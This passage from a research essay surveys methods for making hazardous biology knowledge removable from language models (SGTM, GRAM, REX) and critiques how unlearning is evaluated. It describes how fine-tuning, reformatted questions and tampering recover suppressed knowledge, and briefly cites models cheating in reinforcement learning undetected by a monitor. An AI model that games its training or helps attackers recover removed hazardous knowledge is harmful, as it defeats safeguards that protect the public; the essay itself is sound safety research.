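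The relearning results are more clearly favourable, and by this measure SGTM comes close to removing the knowledge. The SGTM model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to predict biology as well as an ordinary model. The strictly filtered model needed the same amount, the weakly filtered one 85 million, and an ordinary model unlearned with RMU only 13 million. The training set contained about 137 million tokens of biology text (3.7 per cent of 3.7 billion), so relearning took about two thirds of that amount after SGTM and about a tenth after RMU.

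Part of SGTM's resistance may come from the model being slightly worse in general. When the researchers stopped training the filtered models early, so that all the models were equally good on general text, SGTM did about as well as the weak filter. Its loss on biology also fell faster at first than the weakly filtered model's, and Shilov and colleagues infer that SGTM erased some of the knowledge only superficially.

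The model was also surprisingly bad at biology before the deletion, with a compute penalty of 85 per cent even with the reserved part in place. The small reserved part had not learned the subject properly, so SGTM had largely prevented the model from learning biology in the first place. This hardly matters if the developer only wants a safe model, but it defeats the aim of giving vetted users a version that knows the subject. A looser variant, with a larger reserved part and fewer frozen weights, cut the penalty before deletion to 30 per cent. Its penalty after deletion was 88 per cent, so it also kept more biology than the stricter version once the reserved part was deleted.

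### GRAM

GRAM, which stands for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, is a version of this approach for several subjects at once. Roland and colleagues developed it at the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. Each layer has a large core, which is always on, and one small module for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is

h_out = Σ m_i E_i(h_in),

where E_i is the core or one of the modules, and m_i is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off.

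When the model trains on virology, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The module always learns from the text, while the core learns from it only some of the time. On general text, the core always learns, and the training procedure occasionally switches on a random module so that the core works well with or without one. The developer deletes the virology module to produce a model without virology.

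In an experiment with children's stories on 48 topics, Roland and colleagues gave four topics their own modules. One training run produced five configurations, four with a single module on and one with none, while filtering took a separate run for each. GRAM's compute ratio averaged 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep, compared with 0.96 for filtering. With the deadlines module off, GRAM's ratio on stories about deadlines was 0.61, compared with 0.65 for the filtered model.

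The researchers repeated the comparison in models with 800 million weights, using the same four subjects as in their filtering experiments. Alongside filtering, they included low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and MaxEnt. LoRA freezes a finished model and trains a small set of added weights. Here, the finished model had been trained only on general text, and each subject had its own added weights. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains an ordinary model to spread its predictions as evenly as possible on hazardous text.

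Models trained with GRAM or LoRA performed nearly the same as filtered models on general text, on the subjects kept and on the subjects removed. MaxEnt also made the model bad at the removed subjects, but a small amount of further training undid most of the effect. The same training undid much less of the effect of GRAM, LoRA and filtering. That training used only about an eightieth as much text as the model had seen on each subject, and Roland and colleagues expect that more would bring back part of the knowledge even in a filtered model.

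LoRA's success suggests that a developer with good labels can make knowledge removable without GRAM's gradient routing, by training a model without the subject and then teaching it the subject in a separate part. The conditions may have favoured LoRA, though, because there were only about 40 million tokens on each subject. Roland and colleagues doubt that it would remain competitive if the models had much more specialist text to learn.

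GRAM predicted virology as well with all four modules on as with the virology module alone, whereas LoRA got worse on every subject when the researchers combined its added weights. Four GRAM modules can therefore provide 16 models, one for each combination of subjects.

GRAM was also the routing method that beat filtering when half of the training text had no labels, with a compute ratio of 0.60 on the removed subjects against 0.85 for filtering. LoRA did no better than filtering. GRAM's result is good evidence of absorption, but the model still predicted the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does 60% of the way through training.

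The missing labels were also missing at random, so the labelled half was a fair sample of each subject. Real classifiers tend to miss the same kinds of text again and again, and Roland and colleagues leave such errors to future work. (There is some encouraging evidence from a different problem: Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used routing to remove cheating from models even when their monitor never detected certain kinds of cheating.)

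Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at nearly every size, and its effect on the removed subjects grew with size in the same way as filtering's. The exception was the largest model, which did unexpectedly well on virology when it was meant to keep that subject. The researchers attribute this to their training settings. They note in their summary that these comparisons are all relative to ordinary models of the same size. In absolute terms, larger models were still better than smaller ones at the subjects they were supposed to lack.

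No production model uses GRAM. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary and says the company is "not sure it ever will be" applied to its production models. Turning a GRAM model into a chatbot requires further training on text that may touch on any subject, and nobody yet knows how to do this without disturbing the separation.

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* describes a related method for removing individual sources of text, such as one Wikipedia article. The model has a shared pool of extra neurons, and each source uses its own pseudo-random selection of them. To remove a source, the developer stops using its selection, without changing any weights. This works better for withdrawing an article at a publisher's request than for removing a hazardous subject spread over thousands of documents.

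### REX

SGTM and GRAM require a developer to train a new model from scratch. REX is meant to create a removable part in a model that has already finished pretraining. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, designed it for mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the three models they used, has 256 experts in each layer and uses eight at a time.

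REX first measures how often the router chooses each expert for hazardous text and for general text. Suppose it chooses one expert for 30 per cent of hazardous tokens and 28 per cent of general ones, and another for 12 per cent and 1 per cent. Although the router chooses the second expert less often, that expert is more specialised in hazardous text, with a difference of 11 percentage points rather than 2. In each layer, REX copies the eight experts with the largest differences and weakens the originals.

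Further training then widens the separation. Training on hazardous text updates only the copies, while general text runs without them and updates only the original experts. Two extra loss terms train the router to send hazardous tokens to the copies and keep general tokens away from them. After this training, the developer deletes the copies and uses a light version of RMU to suppress the hazardous knowledge that remains in the rest of the model.

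In the Qwen model, deleting the copies lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 80.8 to 32.4 per cent, and on the general exam MMLU from 80.1 to 77.2 per cent. The original model had scored 82.4 per cent on MMLU, so the whole procedure lowered its score by 5.2 points. Across the three models, between 57 and 75 per cent of the MMLU loss in the biology experiments came from ten biology and health subjects, which make up 15 per cent of the questions.

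The fall of 48.4 points also overstates the effect of the deletion, because Jin and colleagues compared two models that had both been through the clean-up. RMU had suppressed the hazardous knowledge in the rest of the network, so only the copies could still supply it. When the researchers deleted the copies without any clean-up, the model answered 62.9 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 83.2 per cent for the original. The clean-up alone lowered the original model's score to 41.6 per cent.

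The copies therefore held enough to restore nearly all of the hazardous knowledge, but the rest of the model held much of it too. REX was better at putting a working copy of the knowledge in a removable part than at removing it from the original parts. Jin and colleagues say that some of the remaining knowledge was in the original experts and some was in parts that process every token, such as attention, which REX's relocation step does not train. This would be expected if the knowledge was entangled before REX began. It also shows the advantage of routing from the start of training, when the rest of the network has not yet learned anything that needs to be removed.

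However, deleting the copies did lower the biology score of another model, Intern-S2, from 79.4 to 64.3 per cent before any clean-up. Deleting the same number of original experts at random left it at 78.9 per cent.

### What further training restores

Developers usually train a model further before releasing it, and users often do so afterwards. Jin and colleagues therefore gave every model the same ordinary instruction-following training, on text with the life sciences removed. After this training, the Qwen model unlearned with RMU scored 78.3 per cent on the biology questions, up from 44.1, while the REX model scored 42.8 per cent, up from 32.4.

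These rises start from different scores, so it is fairer to compare the share of the lost ground that each model regained:

share regained = (score after training − score before) / (original score − score before).

For RMU this is 34.2/39.1, or about 87 per cent, and for REX it is 10.4/50.8, or about 20 per cent.

But the REX figure comes from a test in which Jin and colleagues reattached the copies before the training and deleted them again afterwards, so that the copies could absorb anything the model learned about hazardous subjects. A developer can do this before releasing a model, but someone who downloads the released model cannot, because it no longer has the copies. When the researchers instead trained the model after deleting the copies permanently, its score rose from 32.4 to 63.0 per cent, regaining about 60 per cent of what it had lost. The table gives the biology scores for all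 three models, with the share regained in brackets.

| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| RMU, before training | 44.1 | 37.4 | 29.2 |
| RMU, after training | 78.3 (87%) | 82.0 (97%) | 60.8 (64%) |
| REX, before training | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| REX, trained with copies, which were then deleted | 42.8 (20%) | 55.0 (47%) | 41.3 (17%) |
| REX, trained after deletion | 63.0 (60%) | 64.6 (65%) | 55.7 (49%) |

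REX did better than RMU in every case. For an open-weight model, the last row matters most, and its result is much weaker than the headline one. Even that result may be optimistic, because text on the removed subject would probably restore more than text without any life sciences.

The last row also suggests that the deletion is the more durable part of REX. Without the clean-up, the Qwen model scored 62.9 per cent after the copies were deleted, and Intern-S2 scored 64.3. With the clean-up followed by ordinary training, they scored 63.0 and 64.6. The simplest explanation is that the training undid the clean-up but not the effect of the deletion. Gemma 4 fits this pattern less well. It scored 70.2 per cent without the clean-up and only 55.7 with the clean-up and later training, so some of the suppression must have survived. On cybersecurity, too, all three models stayed well below their scores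 without the clean-up.

### Routing or filtering

A developer who can train a model from the start can either route hazardous text to a designated part of the model or leave it out of training. The essay *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* gives three reasons for routing: it works better when some text is mislabelled, it lets one training run serve users with different permissions, and it might let a developer detect when a model is using dangerous knowledge, by monitoring the designated part or gradually weakening it.

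The results from SGTM and GRAM support the point about labels, within limits. If a classifier catches all the hazardous text, filtering removes the knowledge about as well as SGTM and takes less compute. SGTM's advantage grows as the classifier misses more, at least until there is too little labelled text to guide the routing. Shilov and colleagues also argue that filters will have to improve as models grow, citing evidence that the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant regardless of its size. SGTM's leakage fell as models grew, but the evidence comes only from models of 8 to 64 million weights, a very narrow basis for predictions about leading models.

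The essay's argument about permissions is strong for a company that keeps its models on its own servers but weak for an open-weight release, as are arguments for structured access in general. The idea of monitoring is plausible, but an inactive module proves little unless the knowledge is nowhere else in the network.

One commenter on the essay thought that leading companies would choose on performance and reject routing, because the early experiments showed that removing more knowledge also did more damage to the rest of the model. The commenter also pointed out that filtered models, unlike routed ones, had been shown to resist relearning. Results from SGTM have since largely resolved the second objection at small scale. The first still stands, because SGTM carries a penalty of 5 or 6 per cent on general text, although GRAM's results suggest that the penalty can be smaller.

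Another commenter expected that training signals passing back through the designated part would teach the same material to earlier layers. That could happen with the 2024 method, which left many weights outside the designated part free to learn from hazardous text. SGTM prevents this for labelled text by freezing every other weight, and the leakage measurements suggest that those weights learn little hazardous material from unlabelled text.

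Routing also depends on labelling some text as hazardous, so it shares filtering's weakness against dangerous abilities that a model builds from harmless documents. Cloud and colleagues hoped that routing might help here by isolating a narrower set of abilities than a broad filter would remove, but they conceded that removing one ability may unavoidably harm others entangled with it. Absorption draws in related text whether or not it is dangerous, so while it makes up for missing labels on hazardous biology, it can also pull knowledge of ordinary medicine and chemistry into the part that the developer deletes.

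## What an evaluation can and cannot establish

The fifth premise of the separability argument is that tests can confirm that dangerous knowledge has gone. The evidence on every method so far comes from test scores, so confidence in the other premises depends partly on this one. To get from a score to a claim about danger, a developer has to infer what knowledge a model can use from its answers, what its weights contain from the knowledge it shows under test, and how dangerous it is from questions about less dangerous material. Errors in these inferences can make a dangerous model look safe or a successful method look like a failure.

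### Guessing and elimination

Suppose a model takes a test with four options per question, knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest. Its score is

s = k + (1 − k)/4, so k = (s − 0.25)/0.75.

On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, a score of 40 per cent means that the model can answer about 20 per cent of the questions without guessing. Out of 100 questions, it answers 20 this way and gets another 20 right by guessing on the remaining 80. Raw scores also understate losses. When a score falls from 60 to 40 per cent, a drop of a third, the share of questions the model can answer without guessing falls from 47 to 20 per cent, a drop of more than half.

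The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. A model that can rule out two wrong options on every question scores 50 per cent without knowing any of the answers, yet under the formula it would count as knowing a third of them. WMDP's biology questions are easy to game in this way. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46 per cent. They also found that three open models scored between 50 and 55 per cent when given the options without the questions, and that all three picked the right option on 405 of the 1,273 questions.

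The researchers removed those 405 questions to make a repaired set of 868. The table gives percentage scores for their unfiltered model and for the two models trained on filtered data.

| Training data | All questions | The 405 removed | The 868 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |

How much the strongly filtered model seems to know depends on the test. By the formula, it knows roughly a fifth of the answers in the full set but only an eighth or so in the repaired one. On a second repaired set, where the models never saw the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than guessing.

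The lowest figure isn't necessarily the right one. Filtering lowered scores more on the 405 removed questions than on the rest, which is odd if the removed questions tested only exam technique. Anyone who knows the subject can probably recognise some options as true, so the repair may have removed questions that test real knowledge along with those that can be answered by shortcuts. The second repaired set can also fail to detect knowledge, because a model may have the knowledge but phrase the answer differently.

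A model that guesses the answers to 868 questions will usually score within about three points of 25 per cent, so a score of 27 per cent can't be distinguished from guessing.

### Silence and absence

A test can prove that a model has some knowledge by getting the model to produce it once. A failed attempt proves much less, since another prompt might have worked. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) explain that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. Testers can't try every possible prompt, because possible 20-token strings alone far outnumber the particles in the known universe.

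Small changes to a test can greatly change a model's score. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, re-examined a model protected by TAR, the defence meant to survive thousands of steps of fine-tuning. On the standard version of WMDP's biology test, the model scored about 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. When the researchers asked the same questions in a different format and graded the full written answers, it scored over 45 per cent.

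The error can also be in the opposite direction. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, tested an unlearned model with a prompt designed to revive its biology knowledge. It scored 53.9 per cent when they took the most probable letter, from A to D, as its answer, but 26.3 per cent when they scored what it wrote. The format also changed which unlearning method looked better. In another test, RMU and NPO both appeared to reduce knowledge when the model had to pick a letter, but when it had to write out the answer, NPO tended to give worse results than no unlearning at all.

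Automatic grading of written answers can miss information that a model still reveals. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives an example about an invented author who writes in English. After gradient ascent, the model's answer to a question about her language was mostly meaningless words, and its score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 1.00 to 0.20. But the answer still contained the word "English", so a reader would have learned the fact.

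Even a perfect set of output tests couldn't distinguish suppression from removal, so Che and colleagues propose testing models under changes to their weights and activations as well as their prompts. They compare this to civil engineering, where buildings have to withstand loads several times greater than expected. In 64 of 65 unlearned versions of one Llama model, further training brought out at least as much hazardous biology knowledge as the best prompts did. The UK's AI Security Institute then tried its own prompting methods, which most of Che's team had not seen, and further training matched or beat those in 60 of the 65 models.

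This makes tampering tests useful for closed models too, because they give a cautious estimate of what some future prompt might bring out. The estimate is not a guarantee, since it failed in five of 65 cases, all the models came from one family, and a tampering test can miss hidden knowledge just as a prompt can. O'Brien and colleagues say their own tests give only a lower bound on what a more capable attacker could recover.

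Developers have not always tested their models against tampering. Che and colleagues note that Meta's published accounts of safety testing for Llama 2 and Llama 3, both open-weight models, don't mention tampering. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that judging the worst-case risk of an open-weight release requires an analysis of malicious fine-tuning.

Failing to find the knowledge in a model's activations doesn't show that it is gone either, because a simple classifier may be too simple to detect it. Deeb and Roger point out that classifiers find little in models unlearned with RMU, although people have still extracted the knowledge from those models with carefully written prompts.

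A model may also fail to give dangerous information because its general abilities are damaged. In the comparison by Che and colleagues, a model protected by TAR resisted tampering best, never scoring above 36 per cent on the biology test. But its score on a test of conversation had fallen from 0.78 to 0.12 out of 1, so it could hardly have explained anything. Qi and colleagues found similar damage in a later TAR model. Changing the format of the questions no longer raised its score, but it often gave garbled answers even to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?", and its score on school maths problems had fallen from 74.4 to 4.8 per cent. It had lost only about 11 points on the general exam MMLU, so a developer who relied on multiple-choice exams would have badly underestimated the damage.

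### Whether a test teaches the answers

Relearning tests can produce false alarms. A model that answers correctly after further training may have recovered knowledge it already had, or it may have learned the answer during the test. Feng and colleagues showed that the latter can happen, using Phi-1.5, a small model released before a popular benchmark of invented authors existed. The model could not have known about these authors, but after training on some of the questions, it did significantly better on the others.

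Feng and colleagues attribute the rise to accidental patterns in the benchmark. For example, a name may hint at a nationality, or the right answers may tend to be worded in a certain way. The benchmark also has ten questions for each author, so some of the gain may have come from authors who appeared in both groups of questions. Either way, an evaluator who saw the same rise in an unlearned model could easily have mistaken it for recovered knowledge.

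They make a similar argument about prompts. Choosing among four options takes 2 bits of information, so the right answers to 55 per cent of about 1,300 questions take

0.55 × 1,300 × 2 = 1,430 bits.

Each token in a prompt comes from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so a prompt of 100 tokens can carry up to

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

An automatically generated prompt could therefore, in principle, hold all the answers that a model appears to remember. But the search that produced such prompts in earlier research used the answers to fewer than ten questions, so the model must already have known the rest. Feng and colleagues also found a prompt that raised a small model's biology score from 39.9 to 53.8 per cent, although that model had not undergone unlearning. The prompt may have taught the model some answers or helped it use what it already knew. In either case, a rise of that size after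 unlearning doesn't prove that the unlearning failed.

One good way to meet the objection is to train the model on some facts and test it on others that it can't infer from them, as Deeb and Roger did. They also checked that the training didn't teach the answers, using a model that had never seen their invented birthdays. After training on some of the birthdays, that model scored at most 31.2 per cent on the rest, when guessing would give 25. Each test group had only 157 questions and this was the best of several attempts, so most or all of the difference could be luck.

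That check covered only the birthdays. For hazardous biology, Deeb and Roger had no otherwise similar model that had never learned the subject. Such a model is the other way to meet the objection, because any improvement it makes during the test must come from the test. Suppose the same further training raises an unlearned model's score from 26 to 50 per cent and that of a model that never saw the material from 26 to 44. The training itself then accounts for about 18 of the 24 points, and only 6 suggest hidden knowledge. If the second model reached only 29, then 21 points would need another explanation.

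*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* calls this kind of comparison the gold standard, but it is seldom affordable. O'Brien and colleagues partly fill this gap for biology by releasing filtered models of modest size, which they suggest using to study unlearning.

The objection that retraining teaches a model the answers, rather than recovering them, weakens some published results, especially those on invented authors. But it doesn't account for the main finding that most unlearning only suppresses knowledge. Qi and colleagues trained models treated with TAR and RepNoise on unrelated text, which shouldn't have taught them the answers, and much of the suppressed knowledge came back. The same kind of training recovered no knowledge in the filtered models.

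Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators limit and report how much information a test could put into a model, and give results for several answer formats. They also suggest testing whether a prompt much shorter than the supposedly forgotten text can still make the model recite it. If so, unlearning has failed. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because a model may know a fact without having memorised the sentence that states it.

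### Stand-ins for weapon know-how

Experiments on removal use topics such as medicine, general biology, Spanish stories, family relationships and the lives of invented people as stand-ins for real weapon know-how. These topics differ from weapon know-how in ways that can make removing it look easier or harder than it would be.

Tests that remove facts about invented people probably make removal look too easy, because those facts have few links to a model's other knowledge and usually come from fine-tuning. Tests that remove medicine or general biology may make it look too hard in one respect, because these subjects are very large and tied to many others, and removing a narrow specialism might do less damage. They also make it look too easy in another respect, because Wikipedia's own classifier can identify articles about biology, but no similar label exists for paragraphs that would help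 someone make a weapon.

WMDP comes much closer to testing dangerous knowledge itself, but it is still a proxy. Li and colleagues found in a private test that unlearning the public material also reduced more hazardous knowledge, which is encouraging. That result is little evidence about methods developed since, particularly any that train on the benchmark's own questions, because such a method could make a model fail those questions without removing its knowledge of similar material.

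Knowing facts is also different from being able to use them. O'Brien and colleagues stress that WMDP tests factual knowledge related to biological risk, and that the capability may require other skills, such as interpreting images and using software tools. A model could do well in a quiz about bicycles but be useless to a beginner replacing a gear cable, because it can't tell from a photograph what has gone wrong. The reverse can also happen. The filtered models scored badly when answering from memory but could still use a relevant document in the prompt.

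A model's danger depends on how much more a person can do with it than without it. Removing a hundred facts that are easy to look up may reduce the danger much less than removing a few that cover the step where most novices get stuck. A multiple-choice score counts both kinds of fact equally. Exercises in which people act as attackers come closer to measuring the danger, but they are slow, expensive, and seldom part of research on unlearning.

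### Relative and absolute measures

Many of the most encouraging results compare models of the same size. For example, GRAM's compute ratio on removed subjects fell as models grew, but Roland and colleagues caution that larger models still did better on those subjects in absolute terms.

Removing a subject can seem to work better in a large model than in a small one, even when the large model still predicts text on that subject better. Suppose a small ordinary model finishes training with a loss of 3.0 nats per token on virology text, and a version without virology finishes at 3.1, a loss the ordinary model reached 70 per cent of the way through training. A large ordinary model finishes at 2.2, and its version without virology at 2.6, which the ordinary one reached after 30 per cent of training. The compute ratio has fallen from 0.7 to 0.3, so removal seems much more effective in the large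 model. But the large model without virology still gives the correct token about 50 per cent more probability, on average, than the small model trained on virology.

The ratio is a fair way to compare methods because it measures how much of the available knowledge each one keeps out. It can't show whether a model is safe to release, since an attacker cares about what the model can do, not what it could have done with different training. Absolute loss isn't a direct measure of danger either, because a larger model predicts virology papers better partly by being better at English. Roland and colleagues found that switching off a GRAM module raised the loss mainly on a small number of specialist tokens, so an average over all tokens obscures the change in the tokens that matter most.

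Measurements of resistance to relearning have the same problem. In the GRAM experiments, larger models recovered less of what they had lost, but every model got the same small amount of further training. Roland and colleagues point out that this amount was a smaller fraction of the original training data for larger models, so some of the apparent improvement was to be expected.

The Singapore Consensus describes filtered models as more than ten times as resistant to relearning as models with safeguards added after pretraining. That is a large improvement on a very low base. The longest relearning test that O'Brien and colleagues ran took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and an undated forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, puts the likely cost at about $200. The filtered models had not caught up by then. Still, readers most need to know how much time,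 money and data an attacker would need to overcome the protection, and a developer who reports only the factor of ten leaves that out.

### What a developer may claim

Qi and colleagues compare claims about safeguards to the ratings of safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert burglar with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A buyer can learn from the rating what the testers tried, but it doesn't guarantee that nobody can open the safe. A claim about unlearning should likewise specify what kinds of attack a model withstood, and for how long.

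*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* described TAR as the first method robust to the tests its developers considered, which were 28 variations on fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues repeated three of these tests five times each. The original results fell within the range they found, but the highest score for each test was above 60 per cent, close to the model's score before unlearning. Relying on a single run had made the defence look more robust than it was.

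The developers of TAR also reported an average over all 28 tests, although they already knew that the technique used in two of them could defeat the defence. Suppose a model scores 25 per cent in 26 tests and 60 per cent in the other two. Its average of 27.5 per cent looks almost like guessing, but an attacker needs only one method that works. Qi and colleagues therefore want developers to report the worst case as well as the average, to repeat tests, and to design some of them to target the particular defence's weaknesses.

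*TamperTest* attempts to standardise such tests. It measures a model throughout further training, not just before and after, and condenses the results into a single figure. This should make methods easier to compare, though a single figure can hide a bad result, as an average can.

Applied to unlearning, this advice suggests a scale of claims, from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | What a developer may claim | What remains open |
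|---|---|---|
| The model fails ordinary questions | It seldom gives this information in normal use | Other formats, deliberate prompting, the weights |
| It scores near chance in several formats and still works well in general | It does not give the tested facts in those formats | Deliberate prompting, the weights |
| It also withstands a determined search for prompts | The kinds of prompting tried do not bring out the tested facts | Other prompts, the weights |
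| Its score stays low after training on unrelated text | Shallow suppression is unlikely | Deeper suppression |
| Facts held out of the training stay lost when it relearns others | The tested facts have gone, or the model hides each one separately | Other facts, and capabilities |
| It relearns no faster than a similar model that never saw the material | It has lost the tested knowledge, as far as the training tried can show | Untested hazards, and documents supplied in the prompt |

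The fifth premise is therefore true only in favourable cases. A developer who has a good comparison model or a set of independent facts can come close to confirming that particular facts have been removed from a fairly small model. A developer trying to confirm the removal of a dangerous capability from a leading model will usually have neither. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists guarantees of forgetting among unsolved problems.
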